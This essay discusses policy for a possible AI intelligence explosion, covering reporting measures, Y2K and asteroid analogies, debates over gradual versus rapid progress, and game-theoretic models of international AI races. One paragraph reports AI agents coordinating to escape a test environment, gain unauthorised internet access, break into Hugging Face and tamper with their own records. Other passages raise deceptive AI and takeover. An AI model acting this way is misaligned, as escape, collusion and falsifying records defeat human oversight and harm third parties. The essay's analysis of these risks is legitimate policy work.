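Chan and colleagues group their proposals for policymakers by purpose: finding out how far companies have automated AI research, finding ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and helping society adapt to one. Grouping them by what each would lead to if no explosion occurs is more useful for a government without a reliable probability.

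| | Visibility | Steering and constraining | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-regret | Standard reports on automation; funding for independent measurement | Isolated test environments; war games; prizes for safety research | Emergency plans; medical countermeasures; legal safeguards on government use of AI |
| Triggered by evidence | Outside evaluation before a company uses a system internally; inspectors inside companies | Extra safety requirements before scaling up; pausing particular workloads in data centres | Putting the emergency plans into effect |
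| Costly if wrong | Supervisors with wide access to company secrets | Caps on how fast capabilities may rise; threats to stop another country's programme | Hasty reliance on AI in government decisions |

Reporting is the clearest low-regret measure. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies report the share of research contributions that AI produces, how quickly efficiency is improving, and how they divide spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Companies already collect many of these figures, but Chan and colleagues find that existing laws either don't adequately cover AI used inside the company or don't specify which indicators to report. The figures would improve estimates of whether an intelligence explosion is possible and help detect one. Even if none occurred, governments would have learned a good deal about an important industry.

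Isolated test environments belong in the low-regret group because AI systems have already escaped from environments with weaker isolation. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Instead, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own records. Better isolation would be worth paying for even if AI never became more capable than those agents.

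Medical countermeasures are also useful without a singularity, and work on them can't wait for a trigger. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time.

The most forceful measures are harder to justify in advance. For instance, a cap on how fast capabilities may rise could delay cures without any benefit. Chan and colleagues also warn that governments could abuse such powers. A badly designed mechanism might let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured. That would be a serious harm even without an explosion, and during one it could give that company and its political allies the concentrated power the policy was meant to prevent.

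Governments can keep forceful measures as an option and do the easy preparation early, such as writing down who may order a pause, for how long, on what evidence, and how a court can overturn it. Those limits would be much harder to write in a crisis, when the people seeking the power also have the best excuse for demanding it.

The claim that policy can help therefore has to be defended separately for each measure. It is easy to defend for reporting and emergency plans, which cost little and have benefits that don't depend much on a forecast. It is far weaker for a permanent cap on AI capabilities, because nobody has shown that the benefits of a cap would outweigh its side effects.

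### An asteroid and a computer bug

Planetary defence is a good test of triggers. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) describes how astronomers handled an object about 60 metres across that a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024. The first estimates put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at roughly 0.05%. By 28 January the estimate had reached 1%, the level at which NASA had to notify other parts of the American government and an international network had to notify the rest of the world. The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, fell below 1% two days later and dropped to nearly zero as more observations came in.

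An impact could have been serious. A meteor only about 20 metres across injured more than 1,500 people at Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013. But the 1% level triggered messages and more observations rather than an evacuation, so the alarm had done little harm when the danger disappeared. The rules also worked while wildfires forced NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to shut down a server and officials from a new administration were still learning the procedures. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids* treats the episode as a test of international readiness for rare disasters.

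The world was less ready to deflect the asteroid. NASA had shown in 2022 that it could nudge an asteroid off course by crashing a spacecraft into it. But Nancy Chabot, who led that mission, told The Washington Times (2026) that there was no second spacecraft ready and that nobody could have deflected 2024 YR4 if it had been heading for Earth. Even detection takes years to improve. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that limited funding forced NASA to replan a new asteroid-hunting telescope, which raised its cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and moved its launch from 2026 to 2028. A government that monitors AI but has no means of responding would be in the same position as the astronomers and would have less time to prepare.

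Asteroids are also much easier to forecast than AI progress. Their orbits follow known physics and aren't affected by monitoring, but AI companies can change what they do, or what they report, once they know which figure will trigger a pause.

The Year 2000 bug is a better test of large-scale spending. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending on the problem at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Before 2000, the U.S. Department of Commerce admitted that nobody knew for certain what the economic consequences would be. In the end there were hundreds of faults but no serious disruption.

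When little goes wrong, the preparations could have worked, or there could have been little to fear. The committee concluded that the effort was justified, but it had spent almost two years urging people to make it. Countries that started late also had surprisingly few problems, which weakens the committee's conclusion. The committee suggested that these countries had learned from the early starters, done more work in the final two months than outsiders realised, switched to manual operation, or set their clocks back. These explanations suggest that some cheaper or later preparations could have worked in the United States too, although its systems were more computerised and interconnected.

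In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected the Y2K bug to cause 2–3% of the chips built into other equipment to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower, but organisations had already spent much of the money. Their decisions may have been reasonable given the evidence they had, but earlier testing might have saved a lot.

The spending also had side benefits, as organisations replaced old systems, made inventories of their computers and, in some cases, documented their software for the first time. The committee cited a government finding that some of the spending only brought forward purchases that companies would have made anyway. The $100 billion total therefore overstates the net cost of avoiding the bug.

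Programmers preparing for the Y2K bug in 1999 knew the date of the event, could set a computer's clock forward to see what broke, and knew how to repair a faulty date. Nobody preparing for a singularity has these advantages. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* noted almost ten years later how little people thought about the episode. A government that spends heavily on preparing for AI should keep testing its assumptions, so that it can cut programmes that turn out to be unnecessary before it has paid for all of them.

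## Whether policy for gradual AI progress would be enough

A government that wants to prepare for AI might still doubt that it should prepare for a singularity. AI could change the world as much as electricity did, but slowly enough for ordinary laws and institutions to keep up. Policy for gradual change would then be enough, and planning for a singularity might do harm.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They mean that AI is normal in the way electricity and the internet are. They expect AI to keep getting more capable and to transform the economy over several decades, but they deny that a sudden jump in capability would quickly produce an equally large jump in its effects.

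### Invention, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. In slides on the same subject, published by the World Bank, Narayanan gives the language model as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. Some people then start making simple apps with the editor, and extreme personalisation of software might follow much later.

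Adoption is usually the slowest stage. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only when they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Testing slows the adoption of AI further where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, which showed that the doctor already suspected it. In real hospitals, the tool missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of software that made decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

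They think these limits would hold even if AI research sped up enormously. Suppose a technology takes 5 years to invent, 5 to turn into a product and 20 to spread. If AI made invention ten times faster and changed nothing else, the whole process would take 25.5 years instead of 30.

However, a delay does not limit how much change arrives at once. If research ran ten times as fast for a decade, a century's worth of inventions would still reach people within about ten years of one another, even after a two-decade delay. Fewer changes would arrive at once only if society could absorb a limited number at a time. That seems likely to some extent, since regulators can review only so many drugs and managers can reorganise only so many offices. But the history of electricity can't show how tight the limit would be, because it covers only one technology.

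### Automated research without superintelligence

In November 2026, the same two writers and a colleague took faster progress more seriously in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They sort views by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow it down. Many heads of AI companies take only AI's power seriously, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who see slower capability gains as the main way to keep people safe. Defenders of existing professions and rules take only the bottlenecks seriously. The "missing quadrant" is for people who take both seriously.

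In medicine, an enthusiast might say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic might answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and his co-authors agree with the sceptic about the trials but ask whether governments could speed up drug testing, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation.

They also expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to study automated AI research to get early warning of its effects. They doubt most existing measurements because they use tasks with easily checked results, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. This is good evidence that those agents could not replace a research team, but weaker evidence against an acceleration, which could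 begin while people still supplied the main ideas. Later models may also do better when Kapoor and colleagues repeat the tests.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan reach a similar middle position. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it is less clear how much such automation would speed up AI development or whether it would create severe risks. They still think some preparation is worthwhile.

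### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

To show what this might be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Because people would not think ten times faster to match, it would be like living through the century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

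The forecast rests on the same kind of equation that Chan and colleagues use for AI software, applied to technology as a whole:

g = αS^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is total research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The two exponents again account for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. On the past trend, research effort grows by about 4% a year and technology by 1.25%. For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, then grow by 40% a year to keep up as ideas get harder. Over ten years, research effort would increase about 620-fold in total.

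MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could easily supply this. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort first matches that of all human researchers, then grows fivefold a year for ten years, multiplying about ten-million-fold in total. This leaves a wide margin even if their figures are far too high.

The margin is much smaller if extra thinking can't replace experiments. In a footnote, they consider a case where a growing workforce quickly uses up the tasks that researchers can do in parallel, so progress increasingly has to wait for experiments that come one after another. Multiplying research effort by ten million then speeds up progress only about 13-fold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They accept that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear. Much of their disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about what share of progress has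 to wait for events in the physical world or in organisations.

### Which problems can wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should start work on some problems now, even if AI will become superintelligent and do what people want. These are problems that will arrive before AI can help with them, and problems that will become harder to deal with because some of the options will disappear before then. They think some other problems can be left to AI. Searching by hand for new drugs, for example, has limited value if AI will soon do it far better.

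| Problem | Can it wait for later AI? |
|---|---|
| AI systems take control from people | No, because a hostile system would not help to solve it |
| A small group uses AI to seize power | No, because the group would then control the later AI |
| New bioweapons or swarms of tiny drones | Not safely, since the weapons may come before the defences |
| AI persuasion that damages public debate | No, since it may come before AI that can help govern it |
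| Rights for AI systems that might be conscious | Only in part, because early decisions may be hard to undo |
| Claims to resources in space | Only in part, because countries may soon set lasting precedents |
| Nanotechnology and ways to reshape people's desires | Mostly, because they will probably arrive late |

A chance to act can disappear because early laws set precedents and because treaties and training take years. Rivals such as the United States and China may also have to agree to share power before anyone knows who will win, because that uncertainty gives each of them a reason to share that the winner would no longer have.

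The test is helpful because people can use it to identify things to leave alone, but it requires a forecast of the order in which problems will arrive, and that forecast is less reliable for some problems than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect important new agreements on outer space by around 2027, based mostly on private correspondence with senior international officials. They think the most important work on the rights of AI systems at present is research, which is more sensible than drafting detailed laws for beings that may never exist.

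Several of these problems also do not depend on AI being adopted across the economy. A terrorist needs only one working weapon, and a general planning a coup needs only an obedient army. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their 2025 essay because it would need a separate analysis. In a 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they add that an attacker does not have to go through slow organisational adoption. Their case against catastrophic misuse depends instead on defenders staying ahead of attackers. Slow adoption therefore gives good reason to expect gradual changes in employment, but much less protection against weapons and coups.

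They are also less worried than MacAskill and Moorhouse about losing control of AI. They argue that an organisation would try a system on minor jobs before trusting it with major ones, and would notice if it behaved badly. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power, but they call this an engineering problem and point out that developers can inspect the inside of a model and use other AI systems to detect deception. However, an AI company could give a new system important research work within days of finishing it, long before a hospital or bank had tried it, so the long trial period their argument relies on might not exist where an intelligence explosion would begin.

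### The two policy lists

Both pairs of writers oppose waiting for certainty, and much of what they recommend overlaps.

| Policy | Narayanan and Kapoor | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Track how people use AI and what goes wrong | Agree in advance on a sign that an explosion has begun | Yes, but they would watch different things |
| Government capacity | Hire more technical experts | Pay experts more and let officials use the best models | Yes |
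| Defences | Protect computer networks and screen orders for dangerous biological materials | Stockpile protective equipment and track new pathogens | Yes |
| Public reasoning | Support a free press and teach people about AI | Build AI tools that check claims and make forecasts | Mostly |
| Access to powerful AI | Encourage competition and release models openly | Give many groups access but withhold dangerous knowledge | In part |
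| Limits on development | Reject licences to build or distribute powerful models | Require safety tests before release and try to slow the fastest period | No |
| Rules inside the model | Put the main defences elsewhere | Decide in advance which orders an AI should refuse | Mostly not |
| Digital minds and space | No proposals | Start research and early agreements | Only one list covers them |

The overlap includes many low-regret measures. Narayanan and Kapoor divide policies for resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, into four groups, and they expect the first three to help however AI develops. These three protect democracy and labour markets, build knowledge and expertise, and provide practical safeguards such as early warning systems and whistleblower protections. MacAskill and Moorhouse could accept nearly all of these measures.

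The fourth group includes open releases and competition between regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor think these would make normal AI safer but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would proceed cautiously for now and be ready to change course. That works for regulators, because a government can reorganise them later, but nobody can recall an open model once others have copied it.

Limits on development cause the sharpest conflict. In the sequel, Kapoor and Narayanan say that inspectors can control nuclear weapons to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but that AI has no equivalent. The main techniques are widely known, and openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, they argue, governments should concentrate on preparing for that spread.

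The value of those months depends on which side is right about speed. If research ran ten times as fast as it does today, three months would bring two and a half years of progress at today's pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that getting useful AI help even a few months sooner could matter enormously during an explosion. The same restriction could therefore be very valuable in an explosion even if it would be nearly useless under gradual progress, though it would also be harder to enforce if the cost of training were falling ten times as fast.

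Some safety testing might satisfy both sides. Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. They object much more strongly to requiring government approval for every release, which is close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestion that release depend on passing a test.

The two sides also differ on secrecy. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading country, such as the United States with its allies, could build a large enough lead to slow down safely at the most dangerous moment. To keep that lead, it would need tight security to stop rivals from copying its models. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies know how to build the best models, only their researchers can study the dangers closely. Both concerns are reasonable, and a government could partly address them by protecting the models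 themselves while giving outside researchers supervised access and publishing their findings.

Both sides fear that concentrated control of AI could lead to abuses of power, so they disagree less on this point than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor say that defence against superintelligence requires central control of AI, which makes such ordinary abuses worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, and they warn that merging all advanced AI development into one project could help its leaders seize power. But their plan for a strong lead is in tension with this concern, because a country far enough ahead to slow down safely could also dominate everyone else. Its promise to share would have to be very credible.

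Treating AI as a global danger does not require copying nuclear policy. *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026), a briefing from the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, says that future AI may be impossible to control. It also describes AI as a general-purpose technology held by many private companies, with risks that differ from those arms control was designed to manage. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with the second point.

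### Whether talk of a singularity does harm

Critics also object to making the singularity the main subject of AI policy, however likely it is. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi call it a "scandal" that a science-fiction dream of the 1990s still shapes the debate.

O'Shaughnessy (2023) made an early version of this objection in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute. He warned that fear of superintelligence could be a distraction, and that it could also justify harmful policies and push important people out of the discussion. Tighter controls on chip exports might worsen relations between the United States and China. Licences for training advanced AI might protect large companies from smaller rivals. And if governments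 treated AI as a security matter, they would discuss it in bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, where poorer countries and civil rights groups have no seat.

Some of his evidence is now out of date. He cited self-driving cars as a huge investment that had yet to pay off, but Kapoor and his co-authors now describe them as safer than human drivers. His stronger example was the set of voluntary promises the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023. They applied only to models more powerful than any that existed then, so they did little about the products those companies were already selling.

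Some evidence suggests that the idea of a singularity encourages a race for control of AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI would not be a continuation of earlier technologies even if its effects were gradual at first. It concludes that because AI is not normal, it is more important than ever for the United States and the West to keep control of its direction. An official in Beijing could use the same reasoning to conclude that China should be in control.

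But the same belief leads other people to want a slower pace. Employees of AI companies, for example, asked governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI in the open letter to which Fist and Khan were responding. MacAskill and Moorhouse think abundance should make rivals more willing to compromise, since a guaranteed 80% of an enormous economy is better for almost anyone than an 80% chance of all of it. Countries can also race without believing in a singularity, because ordinary military and commercial advantages are reason enough. The belief raises the stakes, but whether people then compete or cooperate depends largely on whether they trust a rival to keep a promise.

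The worry that incumbents will benefit is more convincing for some policies than for others. The fixed legal costs of a licence are small for a company worth a trillion dollars but may be more than a start-up can afford. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to Congress a licensing scheme that would not have covered his company's existing models. Reporting duties that apply only above a very high level of spending would avoid much of this problem, because they would fall mainly on the incumbents.

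Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs that a government's response to a technology is extraordinary: it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, it restricts people who would not be directly responsible for that harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process, for example through an emergency declaration. They fear that limits on AI would escalate from one model to the next, until governments decided what researchers could publish. In the 1990s, the American government tried to restrict encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

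When they wrote in May 2026, they could cite the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and rumours that AI companies would need licences. In June, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. This supports the fear that governments will use sweeping powers over AI with little warning.

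Belief in a singularity is not necessarily to blame for emergency powers. The dispute behind the supply-chain designation was about whether the military could use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Kapoor and Narayanan were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI's effects on jobs will be gradual but still wants extraordinary intervention because of cyberattacks and biological weapons. The encryption controls of the 1990s didn't depend on that belief either. People who dislike emergency powers would do better to demand time limits and court review than to hope that governments stop worrying about superintelligence.

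Resilience is also politically difficult. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and many other bodies to act together, and that the American government is bad at this. They also report little federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and protection for safety researchers. If governments neglect resilience until something goes wrong, emergency powers may be their only remaining option.

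### What would favour each side

Slow adoption of AI is the easiest evidence to observe and among the least informative. If AI keeps improving while hospitals, courts and power companies adopt it slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about those institutions. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow for a lag of a few years between faster research and faster technological progress, so slow adoption would count strongly against their view only if it continued long after AI had matched human researchers.

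Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. MacAskill and Moorhouse, however, expect AI to outperform the best human forecasters. Researchers can test the forecasting question in public by having AI systems and trained people forecast the same few hundred events. A clear win for AI would weaken the claim that people are already close to the limit of what anyone could predict, though it would not show that an intelligence explosion was coming.

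Open-ended research is a more direct test. If expert reviewers keep rejecting papers by AI agents while scores on easily checked tasks rise, the gap that Kapoor and his co-authors describe is real and lasting. If reviewers begin to accept those papers regularly, one of the main reasons to doubt full automation of AI research will no longer hold. Shorter clinical trials, or robot factories that double their output every year, would be evidence that the physical bottlenecks were easing too.

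Rapid progress inside a company would be much harder to see. A company could use a new model for its own research for months without selling it, so customer surveys and accident records would show nothing unusual. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating the automation of half of machine learning researchers' work as a sign that an explosion has started. That threshold could mislead, because OpenAI's agents took on far more research work in 2026 while its models improved only slightly faster. A much faster rate of improvement in a company's models, without a matching rise in staff or computing power, would be a better sign.

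A government would miss that sign if its policy for gradual progress covered only products on the market. Narayanan and Kapoor already want transparency rules for developers of high-stakes AI, and the government could extend those rules to models that companies use only internally. It would then get an early warning if the gradual view turned out to be wrong, without restricting research in the meantime.

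## Which steps need agreement between states

A government doesn't need other countries' agreement to make its own AI companies report on the models they use internally. It can't require the same of foreign companies, and an intelligence explosion abroad could harm its citizens as badly as one at home. Coordination assumes that some useful steps therefore need agreement across borders.

People sometimes defend this premise by wrongly inferring from a worldwide risk that we need a worldwide government. Whether states have to agree on a step depends on which of them must act and whether they would act anyway. An asteroid heading for the Earth would endanger everyone, but one space agency with the right spacecraft could save them all. Smallpox also threatened everyone, and ending it took work in every country where the virus survived, but it didn't take a world government.

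### Whose effort counts

In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods in a similar way. A global public good benefits people in every country, including countries that did nothing to provide it.

| Type | Whose effort matters | Familiar example | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | One capable actor | Deflecting an asteroid | Discovering how to control a superintelligence |
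| Weakest link | Whoever does least | Eradicating smallpox | Getting every dangerous project to use that discovery |
| Aggregate effort | Everyone together | Cutting carbon emissions | Sharing the benefits |
| Mutual restraint | Everyone able to do harm | Not testing nuclear weapons | Limits on development |
| Coordination | Everyone who uses the rule | Air traffic rules | Common ways to measure AI |

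One laboratory could find a way to control a superintelligence and help everyone by publishing it. But a state that could pay for the research may prefer to let someone else pay. If the work costs $10 billion and is worth $6 billion to each of two countries, neither will fund it alone, although it is worth $12 billion to them together. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international Safety Project partly for this reason. The project would have its own engineers, substantial computing power and access to leading models. It would publish its safety findings, and it could license commercially valuable inventions cheaply to member states to encourage more states to join.

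Rivals can share some AI safety research without a treaty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares this to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange while competing. The comparison works best for findings that give nobody a commercial advantage. A technique that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so the technique's inventor has a reason to keep it secret.

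Publishing a safety method is not enough if some developers ignore it. If ten projects could each cause a catastrophe and nine are careful, the tenth still puts everyone at risk.

Monitoring has the same weakness, but for now there are few places to watch. According to a Reuters summary in The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Each country can start monitoring at home, and together they could watch most of the places where an intelligence explosion might begin. If much smaller machines were enough to start one, many more governments would have to take part.

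If each government measured AI in its own way, their figures would be hard to compare. Agreeing on shared measurements is fairly easy, because everyone gains from using them and hardly anyone gains from using different ones. Rebecca Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, points to the aviation agency that governments founded in 1944 to replace differing national rules.

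Benefit sharing doesn't require every state to take part either. If one rich state gives less, poor people get less, but whatever the others give still helps. A state or a company can start alone, though an agreement might persuade more of them to contribute.

Limits on development are the hard case, because one party's restraint may achieve little if its rivals carry on. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that divide their capacity between research, safety and serving customers. When they race, they put half of it into research, and the risk is 75%. If one laboratory cuts its research almost to nothing, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. The exact percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but the pattern has a general cause, which is that a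 laboratory that drops out leaves the prize for the others to win.

### A game between two states

The usual explanation for why rivals don't hold back is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing no matter what the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Whether this describes competition over AI depends on how dangerous the rivals think AI is.

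Suppose two states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5, from ordinary AI and a stable peace. A state that races alone gets 10 if its project goes well and −10 if it ends in catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is p, racing alone is worth on average

10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p

This is more than 5 only if p is below 1/4.

If the rival races and the state holds back, the state gets 0 when the rival succeeds and −10 when the rival causes a catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and the chance of a catastrophe rises to 2p − p², assuming the two projects could go wrong independently.

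| p | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 8 | −1 | 2.15 |
| 30% | 5 | 4 | −3 | −2.65 |
| 50% | 5 | 0 | −5 | −6.25 |

At 10%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2.15, although both would get 5 if they held back. At 50%, each state does better by holding back, even if the other races.

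At 30%, each state wants to do whatever the other does. If the rival holds back, holding back gives 5 and racing gives 4. If the rival races, racing is slightly less bad than holding back. It is therefore stable for both to hold back or for both to race, so the problem is trust. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither runs off after a hare. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a game of this kind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

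A prisoner's dilemma between two governments becomes a problem of trust if both raise their estimates of the risk from 10% to 30%, even if the technology stays the same. Both must do so, and each must know that the other has. A government that still thinks the risk is 10% will race regardless, and a rival that expects this will race too. Evidence is therefore more useful to the two governments if both believe it than if only one has it.

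A threshold of 25% is very high. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that before the first nuclear test some scientists feared it might ignite the atmosphere, and that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a chance of no more than three in a million. The states in the game accept a much higher risk because they treat a catastrophe as only as bad as victory is good. If they counted it as −1,000 instead of −10, racing alone would be worthwhile only at a risk below about 0.5%.

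### When the other side is already racing

If a state's rival has already started racing, knowing that joint restraint would be better may not help the state. With the payoffs above, racing is the best reply to a race as long as p is below 1/3, a limit that depends on how bad it is to lose.

| Value of losing a race that ends without catastrophe | Racing is the best reply to a race if p is below |
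|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| −5 | 60% |
| −10, as bad as a catastrophe | 100% |

A government that sees its rival's victory as no better than extinction will therefore join a race at almost any level of risk. *The Manhattan Trap* treats the two outcomes as equally bad in its example. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about the same attitude and compare it to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

The more a state fears losing, the surer it also needs to be that its rival will hold back. At a risk of 30%, a state that values losing at 0 should hold back if it is at least 26% sure that its rival will too. If it values losing at −10, it has to be at least 83% sure. *The Manhattan Trap* supposes that the United States sees a 20% chance of China building superintelligence if America does not. In this game, that would make the United States 80% sure that China will hold back, slightly less than it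 would need if it valued losing at −10.

It also matters whether a second project adds to the danger. If both teams would make the same mistake, two projects are hardly riskier than one, so racing remains the best reply to a rival who is already racing unless disaster is certain. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) works through both cases. When the risks add up, its example is a prisoner's dilemma. When they don't, its example, which assumes a higher level of risk, is a stag hunt.

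People also take more risks when they are losing, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In each round of its game, the unsafe choice earns a player more whatever the other player does. But the danger builds up over the rounds, so two players who always choose safety do better overall once the maximum risk passes about 13%. A government that believes it is behind may be the least willing to hold back, even if it understands the danger.

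The two games need different agreements. In a problem of trust, neither side wants to cheat if it believes the other is complying, so inspections that show compliance may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would cheat even on a partner it trusted, so the agreement needs penalties. The case for enforcement is therefore strongest when states think the risk is fairly low, which is also when they see the least reason to sign. At a risk of 1%, each state's payoff would be 5 from joint restraint and about 4.7 from a race. A burdensome treaty could easily cancel out that gain of about 0.3.

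### Whether states already have a duty to act

Some lawyers argue that states have a duty to act even without a new agreement. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) base this duty on the precautionary principle and the human right to life.

They argue that the precautionary principle, which began in environmental law, now applies more widely. Treaties on chemicals and food safety use it, and the European Union's courts have applied it to public health. In 2011 a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal linked it to the general duty of states to take care, and held that this duty applies wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". On this view, a state cannot justify doing nothing by pointing to scientists' disagreement about whether AI could cause extinction. Small island states made a similar argument against waiting for conclusive proof in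 the climate negotiations of 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

The right to life requires a state to protect people from threats, including natural disasters and private companies, as well as to avoid killing them itself. Druzin and colleagues conclude that a state must keep assessing the risk from AI and pass laws that cover the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous projects. The duty can extend to people abroad, since the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that a state may be responsible for serious harm that activities on its territory cause elsewhere. The American government would then have some duty to the girl in Azerbaijan. States may also have to cooperate, as the law of the sea tribunal told Ireland and the United Kingdom to do over a nuclear fuel plant.

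Most of the article's weak points appear in its own footnotes. A World Trade Organization panel said in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a general principle of law. Other lawyers think precaution permits states to act early but does not oblige them to. Druzin and colleagues want developers to bear the burden of proving that their systems are safe, but they admit that this reading of precaution lacks international support. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a 2010 case about pulp mills.

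It is also unclear how likely or how near a threat must be. In some cases the European Court of Human Rights has asked whether the authorities knew of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people, and the threat from superintelligence might well not meet that test. Druzin and colleagues prefer the UN Human Rights Committee's standard of reasonably foreseeable threats. They cite a case in which Torres Strait Islanders complained about the sea levels expected in 10 to 15 years. But the committee did not find that Australia had violated the islanders' right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them.

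Even a clear duty would be hard to enforce. Human rights law doesn't bind companies directly, and neither the United States nor China has accepted the jurisdiction of the European or Inter-American court. Druzin and colleagues also leave open what form regulation should take. States normally have some freedom in how they meet a duty, so reporting rules and emergency plans might be enough. The argument reasonably supports domestic preparation and exchanging information, but not binding collective control, which would still require states to agree on common limits.

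### Five forms an agreement could take

| Form | What it would do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| International agency | Carry out research, set standards or inspect | Members supplying money, staff and access |
| Verified treaty | Limit the most dangerous development | Catching cheats in time |
| Ban on superintelligence | Forbid anyone to build it until it is safe | A clear line well short of the danger |
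| Club of leading states | Let the strongest AI powers make rules for themselves | Including the main rivals |
| Deterrence | Threaten to disable any bid for dominance | Finding and damaging a project without starting a war |

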